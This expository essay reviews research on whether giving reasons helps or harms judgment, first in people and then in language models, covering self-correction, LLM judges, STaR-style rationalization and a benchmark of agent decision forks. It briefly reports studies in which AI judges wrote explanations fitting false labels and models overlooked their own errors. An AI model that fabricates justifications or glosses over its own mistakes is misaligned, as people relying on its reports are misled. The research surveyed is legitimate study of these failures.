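Predictions about basketball games, unlike tastes, can be checked against results. In a 1999 study by Halberstadt and Levine, self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games in one round of the US college tournament. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter from a book on forecasting that tournament, those who listed three reasons for each prediction were right 65.2% of the time, and those who relied on gut feeling were right 70.4% of the time. The difference is less than half a game out of eight. Halberstadt and Levine also told the second group not to analyse their picks, so the study compares reasoning with deliberately avoiding it, not with what people ordinarily do.

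Both groups did worse than the betting market's favourites, which won 78.1% of the time. Halberstadt and Levine offered two explanations. The first, which this result supports, is that searching for reasons brings to mind specific facts about the teams, and these crowd out the teams' overall records. The second is that experts pick winners by an automatic skill, like riding a bicycle, that too much thought disrupts. If the first is right, experts might do better by starting from the records and then giving reasons for any departure from them.

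If that explanation is right, knowledge could make the problem worse, because a fan who knows more can think of more reasons for backing either team. In a 2001 study, Kiesler and colleagues found that the people who knew most about basketball were the worst at picking winners. The reasons these people gave showed that they relied too much on specifics. Knowledge didn't seem to harm the judgment of the women who knew about art in this way, perhaps because their reasons agreed with one another. Expertise may therefore protect a judgment only when the facts an expert can easily cite also predict the outcome.

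People may not notice when analysing their reasons makes their judgment worse. In 1995, Wilson and LaFleur found that people who analysed their reasons for acting in a certain way became worse at predicting whether they would act that way, but more confident in their predictions.

In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) scored people's judgments on an "intuitive" task and an "analytic" task against an objective standard. Explicit reasoning made judgments worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one. Results like these make it hard to defend any general rule for or against asking for reasons.

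Describing something can worsen people's judgment of it even when nobody asks them for a justification. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. People who then described the robber's face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had done an unrelated task. They called this effect verbal overshadowing. It resembles the effect of giving reasons, since here too people rely on many features that they can recognize but not describe.

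Later studies suggested that the effect was smaller, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories, following plans registered in advance (*Registered Replication Report*, 2014). When people described the robber straight after the video and waited 20 minutes before the line-up, the description lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points. When they waited first and described him just before the line-up, it lowered them by 16 points. Verbal overshadowing is real, but it depends heavily on timing. The two schedules differed both in how fresh the memory was when people described the robber and in how recently they had described him when they saw the line-up, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

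### Recalling similar cases and weighing cues

A teacher might grade an essay by adding up points for its argument, style and accuracy, or by comparing it with earlier essays she remembers. Psychologists call the first method cue abstraction and the second exemplar memory. A teacher who adds up points can list them as her reasons, but one who relies on resemblance may have few reasons to give. Having to give reasons might therefore push people towards adding up points, which would help only where that method works.

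Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017), tested this by having people estimate how poisonous various cartoon bugs were, from 0 to 50. Each bug had four features, such as the length of its legs, with values *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub> between 0 and 5. In one experiment, a bug's toxicity was a simple weighted sum:

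*y* = 4*x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub> + 2*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>4</sub>

In the other, the features also multiplied one another:

*y* = (4*x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub> + 2*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>4</sub> + 2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub>) / 8.5

A bug that scores 5 on the first two features and 0 on the others has a toxicity of 35 by the first formula but about 4 by the second. People can learn the first formula by working out what each feature contributes, but they tend to handle the second better by remembering similar bugs.

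Everyone made 250 practice estimates and saw the correct value after each one. For 20 randomly chosen estimates, some participants also had to explain their answer so that another person could reproduce it. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that explaining would make people less accurate with the multiplying formula and more accurate with the simple sum.

Neither happened. With the multiplying formula, the typical error on new bugs was 6.2 points for the 49 people who gave justifications and 5.5 for the 48 who said nothing about their estimates. Another 47 people, who only stated how much each feature contributed, had an error of 5.7. The results were five to six times as likely if the conditions made no difference as if they did. With the simple sum, the error was 6.2 points for the 55 people who gave justifications and 5.8 for the 55 who didn't, and the results were about 11 times as likely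 if justification had no effect as if it helped. People who gave justifications were no more likely to use cue abstraction in either experiment.

But the design gave the reasons little chance to do harm. People justified an estimate only after entering it, and they couldn't know in advance which estimates they would have to explain. They also soon saw the correct value, which could expose a bad theory in their explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, too, that 20 justifications may have been too few to change how people made their judgments. In the jam and poster studies, by contrast, people gave their reasons before they decided.

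The explanations were a poor guide to who was good at the task. Hoffmann and colleagues scored each explanation by how much information it contained, and these scores had almost no correlation with accuracy in the first experiment (−0.03) and only a weak one in the second (−0.16). Most people mentioned superficial features. Someone choosing between these judges would learn far more from their past results than from their explanations.

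Some evidence suggests that people change their method when they know someone is watching. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which DeCaro and colleagues videotaped people as they learned to sort objects into categories. Being filmed made people worse at learning categories that required them to combine several features by feel, but not categories that followed a simple rule. This was probably because they more often dropped their intuitive method and tried explicit rules. However, they were only filmed and did not have to explain themselves.

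### The same tasks for language models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested language models, with and without a chain of thought, on six kinds of task that people tend to do worse on when they deliberate. Written reasoning also made the models do worse on three of them: recognizing strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, matching faces, and learning categories with exceptions. In the most striking comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 36.3 percentage points lower on the letter strings than GPT-4o did when it answered directly. These are different models, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

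Written reasoning did not consistently harm performance on the other three tasks. One of these was choosing an apartment from a long list of features. People struggle with this partly because they can't keep all the features in mind, but a model can look back at the list. The comparison with people therefore holds only when the difficulty comes from the task itself, such as a pattern that no short verbal rule captures, rather than from the limits of human memory.

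o1-preview and GPT-4o are now obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. More recently, a research forecaster built by Mule and colleagues was less accurate when it argued before answering. This suggests the problem may persist, although the forecaster's two versions also differed in their training.

### When an unexplained judgment deserves protection

An intuition is worth protecting from bad reasons only if it is likely to be right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two requirements. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. They thought firefighting and much of medicine met the first requirement, but long-term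 political forecasting and stock picking did not. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to her skill.

Some nurses who care for premature babies could tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests detected it, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses identified signs they had used. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. If the researchers had asked for general reasons, the nurses might have relied on the textbook signs and doubted judgments that were right.

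Asking people for reasons is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy when they are skilled at a decision but can't explain how they make it. They would often have chosen correctly, but the reasons they find often favour another option. They must also be free to change their answer to fit those reasons. If the answer is already fixed, as in the experiments with bugs, giving reasons can't change the accuracy of that choice.

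If the answer is final before reasons are given, the reasons can't correct it. People who have already taken a position also tend to defend it, as Tetlock and colleagues found. To test whether fixing the answer first is still worthwhile, the laboratory can use past projects whose results are available to it but not to the system. It would record the system's pick for each pair of experiments, ask for reasons, let the system choose again, and count how many right picks the system abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected.

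## Invented reasons that guide later decisions

Someone who invents a reason for a choice she has already made may come to believe it and act on it later. The woman who talked herself out of liking a Monet may have made a worse judgment as a result, but Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that invented reasons improve people's decisions on average.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

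Cushman, a psychologist, observes that people often do sensible things without having reasons for them. Instincts, habits and social norms tend to push people towards useful actions because they were shaped by evolution, past rewards or the experience of earlier generations. But they don't work through beliefs and desires. For example, a crawling baby draws back from a ledge without thinking that falls are dangerous.

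After acting on instinct, habit or a norm, a person may ask herself why she did it. She works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act rational and adopts them, although they played no part in causing it. She can then use them to plan, including in situations that the instinct, habit or norm doesn't cover.

Cushman's best example comes from Fiji, where a taboo stops indigenous women from eating certain seafood while they are pregnant or nursing. Most of these foods are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but the women don't know this precisely. Suppose a mother avoids shellfish only because everyone else does, and then tells herself that she avoids it because it is dangerous. This explanation is false, because she was following the taboo before she believed the shellfish was dangerous. But the shellfish really is dangerous, and her belief lets her draw conclusions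 that the taboo doesn't contain, such as that she shouldn't let her baby eat it or serve it to someone who is ill. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction". It isn't perfectly reliable, because the taboo also covers some related seafood that is harmless, and the mother will come to believe that this is dangerous too.

Habits are a harder case for the theory, because the experiences that train a habit should already have taught the person whatever there was to learn. Cushman answers that the person may have forgotten the lesson or never put it into words. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving might explain that she wanted to win the point quickly while her opponent was off balance. If she adopts this as an aim, she can use it to plan.

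The philosophers Berthelette and Kalbach, in a commentary published with Cushman's article, object that a successful habit still rests on the belief and desire the person had when she formed it, so she doesn't need to invent them afterward. Cushman replies that some habits form directly from a history of rewards, without the person having any idea why the action works. Such a habit is the closest human counterpart to the system that picked experiment A, which also learned from results.

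### Working backwards from an action

Engineers face a similar problem when they want a machine to learn by watching people. Instead of learning which actions earn a reward, a program that uses inverse reinforcement learning observes someone's actions and infers the goal that would best explain them. Cushman thinks that people who rationalize do roughly the same with their own actions, and infer beliefs as well as goals. For an action *a*, desires *d* and beliefs *b*, he writes the inference as

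P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*)

The left side is the probability of the desires and beliefs, given the action. It is proportional to how likely they would make the action, multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. Including prior plausibility excludes silly explanations. Someone who recoils from a snake could suppose that snakes shoot crossbows, but she already knows that animals can't use them. Cushman claims only that simpler mental processes may approximate this calculation, not that people carry it out.

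The formula treats the action as the product of beliefs and desires, even when something else produced it. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the Fijian mother first gives the shellfish a 10% chance of being dangerous. She assumes that she would avoid it with probability 0.9 if she thought it dangerous, and with probability 0.2 if she thought it harmless. Having noticed that she avoids it, she calculates

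(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33

and now gives it a 33% chance. But the taboo caused her behaviour, so she should have asked how often the taboo applies to dangerous seafood and how often to harmless seafood. If it covers 90% of the dangerous kinds and 20% of the harmless ones, 33% is exactly right. If it covers half of each, her behaviour carries no information about danger, and she should have stayed at 10%. Because she has mistaken the cause of her behaviour, she arrives at 33% in both cases.

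A person may also count the same evidence more than once. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, imagine someone who walks her dog along the road instead of the river, partly because of impulses she isn't aware of. She explains her choice by deciding she is afraid of the river route. The next day the impulses are still there, and the fear adds to them. Her reluctance is now greater than the fear alone would explain, so she concludes she is more afraid than she thought.

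Put in symbols, if the impulses have strength *s* and she adjusts her fear after each walk to match her total reluctance, then

new fear = *s* + old fear

Her fear grows to *ns* after *n* walks, although she has learned nothing about the river. Stanford and colleagues point out that this would be harmless only if the impulses were always right, in which case she would gain nothing by reasoning about them.

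In his reply to the commentaries, Cushman accepts that the mind needs a way to decide which of its influences to trust and which to adjust. He suggests that research on how people switch between habit and planning may explain how it does this. The dog walker could also break the cycle by recognizing today's reluctance as the same one she explained yesterday, but she would need a more accurate account of her own behaviour to do so.

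### Having to live with a stated reason

Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, describes a benefit that doesn't depend on whether the original act was wise. Giving a reason for one act means endorsing it for others. Someone who says she bought a book so she could write notes in it accepts that being able to write notes in a book counts in favour of buying it. If she had said she bought it because it was purple, she would have had to count that in favour of every purple book, and would probably have seen that it was a poor reason. The pressure to be consistent therefore helps her work out which reasons she is willing to act on.

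Stated reasons can also become true. In another of Summers's examples, someone stops eating meat because his best friend has stopped, but says he did it for ethical reasons. As he repeats this explanation, he comes to see the force of the ethical argument and eventually avoids meat because of it. His initially unfaithful rationale has become faithful, a change that nobody could have predicted by checking it against his original motive.

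Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues describe a similar process in a commentary on Cushman. They argue that a person who puts a belief about herself into words adopts something like a policy, and then keeps what she says and commits to in line with it. Her story is false about the mechanisms that produced her behaviour, but it can describe a real pattern in that behaviour and influence what she does next. Other philosophers have also defended such false accounts. Summers wrote his paper for a journal issue on false but useful beliefs, edited by Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett. Even Ellis and Schwitzgebel, who criticize Cushman, cite Bortolotti when they grant that rationalization may substantially benefit a person's knowledge or understanding.

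Schwitzgebel and Ellis think, however, that the harms of rationalization usually outweigh the benefits, because people who rationalize typically end up more confident than their evidence warrants and worse at criticizing their own reasoning. This threatens the benefit that Summers describes, since a person must notice an inconsistency before it can expose a bad reason.

In a 2002 experiment, Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner asked people to evaluate college applicants. Some applicants had excellent school records and mediocre admission test scores, while others had the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to say that test scores mattered more when a Black applicant had the weaker scores, and that school records mattered more when a Black applicant had the weaker record. Most of them would presumably have denied being prejudiced. Either standard is reasonable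 by itself, so checking for consistency would reveal the bias only if the same person judged both kinds of applicant and remembered what she had said about the first.

People can also drop a reason without giving up the conclusion. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's studies of "moral dumbfounding", participants read about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of birth control and come to no harm. Most participants say it was wrong. When an interviewer reminds them about the birth control, they stop mentioning birth defects and suggest that the sex will damage the siblings' relationship. When the interviewer rebuts that too, they try another reason, and eventually say they just know it is wrong. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these studies, and a person may have a good objection that she can't express, but rebutting participants' reasons clearly did little to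 change their verdicts.

Ellis and Schwitzgebel explain in their commentary on Cushman that if someone believes a conclusion because of the reason she gives, other people can change her mind by refuting that reason or showing that it doesn't support the conclusion. If the reason is a rationalization, she will look for another one, and nobody will examine the real basis of her belief. For example, the person who kept the newspaper seller's $20 could still keep it after someone refuted the argument about damp newspapers.

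Summers allows that rationalization may do more harm than good. His argument works best for someone like the new vegetarian, who makes similar choices every day and has told other people why. The cognitive scientists Altay and Mercier, also commenting on Cushman, think that most of the pressure to act on stated reasons comes from other people. Someone who explains a decision by her values implies that she will follow those values in future, and her reputation suffers if she doesn't. So reasons given in private, or for a decision that won't recur, should have less effect on the person's later choices.

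### Evidence that invented reasons carry forward

Experiments on choice blindness provide some of the most direct evidence that an invented reason can persist after the choice it explains. Researchers secretly swap the outcome of a person's choice. Many people miss the swap and give reasons for a choice they never made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether the swap affected later decisions. They asked people which of two faces was more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. When people rated the faces again, they gave higher ratings to rejected faces they believed they had chosen, and they were more likely to pick those faces in a second round of choices.

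Political opinions can shift in the same way. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report two such experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In the first, 140 participants gave their opinions on current political issues, and the researchers used the choice-blindness method to mislead some of them about what they had answered. Their attitudes changed, and the changes lasted. A false belief about one's earlier answer could cause such a change by itself, but Strandberg concludes in his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, that the reasoning people invented to defend answers they hadn't given played an important part in changing their attitudes.

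Invented reasons don't guide everyone's later decisions. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, who carried out much of this research, report in their commentary on Cushman that some participants accept a swapped choice, argue for it, and later make their original choice again. Others accept the swap but can't think of a reason for it. The researchers ask whether Cushman must call this second group irrational, and whether the people who ignore their own arguments make the best use of whatever lay behind their first choice.

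These experiments are evidence that invented reasons influence later decisions, but not that they improve them. The researchers chose the answer that people had to explain, and it contradicted their original answer. If the original answer reflected something useful, such as years of experience with the issue, the invented reasons led people away from it.

Cushman replies that psychologists deliberately study situations in which rationalizing would be a mistake, because a useful inference would be harder to tell apart from ordinary reasoning. He adds that people may be right to learn little from an artificial choice. In a 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people clicked on one of two nonsense words, which supposedly contained hidden information about two holiday destinations. The experimenters then told them which destination they had "chosen", but had assigned it at random. Believing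 that they had chosen a place changed people's preference by only 0.06 points on a 6-point scale. By contrast, someone in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece may learn something about what she wants by trying to say why.

This reply fits the holiday experiment better than the political ones. People who think they have just answered a survey have good reason to assume they meant their answers, so they draw a fairly reasonable conclusion from false evidence. A person who misremembers a real decision could do the same without being tricked.

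### Testing for better decisions

One commentary criticized Cushman for providing surprisingly little evidence of when the promised benefits occur, and set out what his theory should predict. If rationalizing past actions produces useful information, then training people to do it should improve their later plans, preventing it should make those plans worse, and people who do it often should plan better than people who don't. The choice-blindness experiments don't test these predictions, because they measure whether people's attitudes change, not whether their plans succeed.

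The evidence is indirect and mixed. Tierney and Uhlmann, in another commentary, report that people who rationalize gender bias in hiring decisions tend to show more of it. Cushman replies that this may show only that rationalizing bad behaviour is bad, and asks whether people who rationalize acts of charity become more generous. He also mentions cognitive behavioural therapy, an effective treatment in which patients reflect critically on the causes of what they do. But the therapy involves much more than explaining past actions, and patients try to identify the real causes. More self-explanation also isn't always better, since people who dwell persistently on their past actions tend to be depressed and anxious.

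Research on the bat-and-ball puzzle is more encouraging for Cushman. According to the psychologist Wim De Neys, people who solve it often get the right answer immediately but can't explain it until they have thought about it. Their reasons are still good ones that other people can check, even though they come after the answer. But the finding doesn't show that these people do better on the next puzzle. In the logic experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people who had the wrong answer also found arguments for it and usually kept it.

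Cushman answers his critics as a group by distinguishing two functions of rationalization. "Self-serving" rationalization makes a person look better to herself or others, and he accepts that it generally makes reasoning worse. "Self-benefitting" rationalization extracts information from habits, instincts and norms, and should generally make reasoning better. He doesn't know whether the two use the same mental mechanism, and he agrees that the key question is whether the self-benefitting kind happens at all.

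The distinction lets him answer the criticism that he ignored rationalization's bad side, but it offers limited help in deciding whether to ask for reasons. If one mechanism serves both functions, the same request could prompt either kind of explanation, and both may sound equally sincere. Someone who wants only the useful explanations would have to check them against results.

### Better decisions or better partners

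Several commentators think people rationalize for the sake of their relations with others. Stanford and colleagues prefer the account that rationalizing helps mainly by making people predictable. Someone whose actions all follow from coherent beliefs and desires is easier to cooperate with than someone driven by competing impulses, even if some of the beliefs are false.

To support this, they cite cases in which people fit their factual beliefs to their moral views. In their own 2016 study, people judged that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. In a 2012 study by Liu and Ditto, when an argument changed people's views on the morality of the death penalty, their views on whether it deters crime changed too. Their beliefs became more coherent, but not because they had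 learned anything about deterrence.

Altay and Mercier propose a related account based on reputation, which they argue predicts the evidence better than Cushman's. If rationalizing existed to improve a person's own decisions, it shouldn't depend much on who is watching, yet people are less likely to rationalize what they do in private. Their reasons also vary with the audience. In a 2000 study by Briley and colleagues, asking people to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, so each group moved towards what its own culture would find easier to accept.

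Cushman replies that social benefits and better information can go together. Advice to eat a particular cookie is useless to someone who is allergic to peanuts, but she learns what she needs to know if the speaker explains, "I eat these because I love the peanuts in them." Explaining a habit helps other people adapt it to their own circumstances, provided that the explanation is right. If the speaker actually likes the cookies for another ingredient, a listener who buys a different peanut cookie on his advice may be disappointed.

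Dee's excuse for going to the movie was a poor guide to her next choice. But if a decider adopts the false reason she gave and lives by it, others may be able to use it to predict what she will do. Her colleagues can then rely on her to act as she said she would, which is useful to them whether or not she is acting well.

### When the original act deserves to be a guide

According to Cushman's theory, rationalizing an act helps only when the act carried good information. He gives the example of a person who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake. If she rationalizes this, she will decide either that the cookies are in the living room or that she never wanted any. That false belief or misleading desire may cause further mistakes. People should therefore dismiss some of their actions as errors, as someone might after jumping away from a rubber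 snake. Cushman admits that he can't yet say exactly how they decide which ones to dismiss.

Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg, in their commentary on Cushman, argue that many important actions in modern life carry little good information. A person who drives to work every day gets constant feedback, so her habits are likely to be sound. Choosing an education, a spouse or a pension plan offers few chances to learn, and people's instincts and customs developed under different conditions. The Weinbergs describe a worker who saves little for retirement because he has unconsciously copied his older colleagues, who have a more generous pension scheme. He then invents a justification for saving little. If he knew that he was copying them, he could easily notice the difference in pensions, but his invented reason hides the copying from him.

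Cushman concedes that instincts, norms and habits go out of date faster than they used to, but thinks people may adjust how much they trust them as circumstances change. He also accepts the psychologist Jesse Graham's point that what helped people to survive and reproduce may not be morally right. The Weinbergs say it is an open empirical question whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

The system that picked experiment A meets Cushman's condition better than the worker does, because it learned from the results of thousands of projects. But the invented reason also has to capture the good information behind the choice, and the system's claim about errors in the data does not. Many explanations fit a single pick, so the laboratory would do better to look for a rule that fits hundreds of the system's picks. The laboratory might find that the system tends to pick proposals that change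 one thing at a time, and could test that rule on past projects before relying on it.

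## Language models that explain an answer they already have

An explanation that a language model writes after its answer can't have produced that answer, but it may still be useful. It might help a reader see that the answer is wrong, or help the model notice this when it reviews its own work. Developers can also use such explanations as training data. They often have questions with known answers but no written reasoning, and they can ask a model to supply it. Explanations that work well as training data may not help anyone find errors, so each use needs its own evidence.

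### What a checker can find in a late explanation

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had language models answer questions about short passages and explain their answers. Many explanations contradicted the passage or failed to support the answer. But the models were wrong more often when their explanations contradicted the passage, so Ye and Durrett could use the contradictions to flag doubtful answers, whether or not the explanations reflected how the models chose their answers.

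An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined how 20 models explained why a request had failed. Some requests had failed for several reasons, so an explanation could name a real obstacle and still be useless to someone who removed only that one. Three judge models each rated 2,800 of these explanations, and they approved nearly all of them when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna distinguished good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.97), while Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67.

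The researchers knew which judges to trust because they could work out the true answer in every case. The head of the laboratory can't do that, but she can ask a reviewer whether removing errors from the data would improve accuracy by more than a new design could. She would learn little by asking only whether the data contain errors, because most datasets do.

### Asking a model to correct itself

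Stav and colleagues distinguish "intrinsic" self-correction, in which a model uses only its own knowledge, from revision with outside help, such as search results or a program's output. In a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) split self-correction into noticing an error, locating it and repairing it, and tested three models on 500 mathematics problems each. The models noticed between 10% and 82% of their errors, but those that noticed more didn't necessarily correct more. Claude noticed only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. All three models did worse when given hints about an error's location.

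The same study found that GPT-3.5, which had solved 66% of the problems, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek, which had solved 94%, corrected 16.7%. Its proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Models also seem to be more lenient towards their own work, like the people in the logic experiment by Trouche and colleagues. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models missed errors in their own text that they caught when the errors came from outside. On two sets of mathematics problems, models used 179.5% and 73.6% more of the words that typically introduce a correction when responding to outside errors. Adding "But" or "However" after a model's own error made it more likely to correct itself, which suggests that it had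 the necessary knowledge but wasn't using it. The laboratory might therefore get a more critical review by showing the system its own case for A as if someone else had written it.

A model's explanation of a past mistake is poor evidence that it will avoid the next one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify a teenager's writing, and compared their explanations of their errors with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. The explanations could conflict with the same model's performance in those other sessions. An explanation given in one session also can't improve the model's answers in the next unless someone supplies it again or trains the model on it.

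### Judges that explain before or after the verdict

Developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers or pick the better of two. A judge can give reasons before its verdict, after it or not at all. If writing reasons improves its judgment, it should do best when it gives them first.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 models used as judges were more accurate and consistent when they reasoned before answering. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation, although the strongest ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved on hard comparisons. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) suggests that the benefit depends on the task. Reasoning helped judges of mathematics and code, who had to check intermediate steps.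 It made little difference for short factual answers, and it sometimes did harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations, much as giving reasons did in the jam study.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) had three models check factual claims and found that changing only the order of verdict and justification had small effects. Justifying first raised accuracy by 2.8 points for two of the models and lowered it by 1.5 points for the third. One of the three, LLaDA-8B, fills in words anywhere in the text over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so the researchers could see when it settled on a verdict. It did so within the first few steps whichever order they asked for, long before it finished the justification. Making it write most of the justification before settling on a verdict lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*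 (2026), a different model, used as a judge, agreed better with human raters when it gave its score before the explanation.

Two findings make an early verdict less surprising. Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer before its reasoning began. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) could read a model's judgment from its internal state before the model gave a verdict.

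An explanation occasionally overturns the verdict it follows. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that judges opened with one verdict and then argued their way to the other in up to 5.5% of comparisons. They also studied 924 comparisons in which a judge would not have begun with a verdict. When they forced it to, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write first. The laboratory should therefore be careful when it records the system's pick before asking for reasons, because if the system hasn't yet settled on a pick, the recorded one may reflect only which experiment was listed first.

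*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) put false labels on summaries and found that judges frequently wrote explanations to fit the labels. The study covered only summaries and gave no confidence intervals, so it doesn't establish how common this is.

Training may help a model benefit more from reconsidering its answer. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, first trained a judge to write its reasoning and then a score. They then removed the score, asked the judge to reconsider, and rewarded the result. The judge gained 1 point for correcting a wrong score and 0.5 for keeping a right one, but lost 0.5 for remaining wrong and 1 for changing a right score to a wrong one. This second stage improved its judgments on tasks that needed more reasoning. But the rewards depended on knowing the correct scores, so the judge had learned from outside feedback,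 which intrinsic self-correction lacks.

### Reasons written with the answer in view

Training a model on explanations of known answers goes back to *STaR*, a method published by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022. A model writes its reasoning for each question in a training set, and the researchers keep the reasoning that led to the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask it to write reasoning that leads to that answer, a step they call "rationalization". They then remove the hint, train the model on the reasoning as though it had found the answer by itself, and repeat the process with the improved model.

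On a set of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 60.0% with direct fine-tuning, 68.8% with *STaR* without rationalization, and 72.5% with *STaR* and rationalization. Training on written reasoning did better than training on answers alone, and adding reasoning written with the answer in view improved the score a little more. Part of that extra gain may have come from harder questions, since the model had no reasoning to learn from on questions it kept getting wrong unless it was shown the answer. The model is very old by current standards.

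Zhang et al. (2026), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, similarly had models infer the thinking that might have led people to their ratings, then used it to improve judge models and their written guidelines. The judges then agreed more closely with human raters. This shows that the inferred thinking was useful, but it may not have been accurate, since nobody had recorded what the raters really thought.

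### Choosing between directions before the outcome is known

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the method in *The Tasteful Agent* to train a kind of research taste. They collected records of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files, and looked for "decision forks" where an agent could go in either of two directions. Some forks came from pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. Others came from single attempts in which an agent took one direction, hit an obvious failure and recovered by taking another.

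Each fork becomes a question *x* = (*q*, *h*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>), where *q* is the task, *h* is the record up to the fork, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the two directions. The right answer is the direction that led to the better result. The model that answers the question gets no information from after the fork.

In one example, an agent had to repair a language model after someone corrupted the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary. The agent noticed that the numbers were much smaller than in a healthy model. It could scale them all up, testing a finer range of values, or keep the corrupted table and train it on more text. In the recorded attempts, scaling reduced the model's error score only from about 10.5 to 10.15, while training reduced it to 7.38, even though the evidence available before the choice had seemed to favour scaling.

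Pan and colleagues discarded questions that all four of their judge models could answer from the wording of the options alone. They also required all four judges to confirm the recorded answer after reading everything that happened. Of 4,657 candidates, 502 remained, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. Two human reviewers who saw what happened next agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear preference.

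The resulting test, Taste-Bench, presents every question twice with the options in opposite orders, and a model gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over engineering and research.

The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but only 21.0% when an observer would have needed to see further work. Allowing more reasoning before the answer made almost no difference. Between the lowest and highest settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest on the questions they were worst at. This makes sense if the evidence they needed didn't exist yet, although Luna did improve from 43.8% to 54.5% on the small set of research questions.

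### How the student learned

Pan and colleagues then tried to train better judgment into Qwen3.6-27B, using only the engineering questions. The same model served as both teacher and student. The teacher saw each question along with a note that described the right direction and the one to avoid, then wrote its reasoning and answer. It chose the right direction in 638 of the 639 answers the researchers kept. The student saw the question without the note, and training adjusted it to give each word of the teacher's text the same probability as the teacher did.

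They split the questions into two halves that shared no tasks, trained one student on each half, and tested each student on the other half. The figures below combine both tests.

| Measure on unseen tasks | Random guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 25% | 30.0% | 47.9% |
| Average over the two orders | 50% | 42.7% | 62.4% |
| One decision combining both orders | 50% | 53.1% | 73.6% |

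Before training, the model's average accuracy across the two orders was below chance, perhaps partly because unreadable answers count as wrong. The last row, calculated from the counts that Pan and colleagues report, avoids this problem by adding the probabilities the model gave each option across the two orders. The gain is still about 20 points, so the training did more than make the answers readable or consistent.

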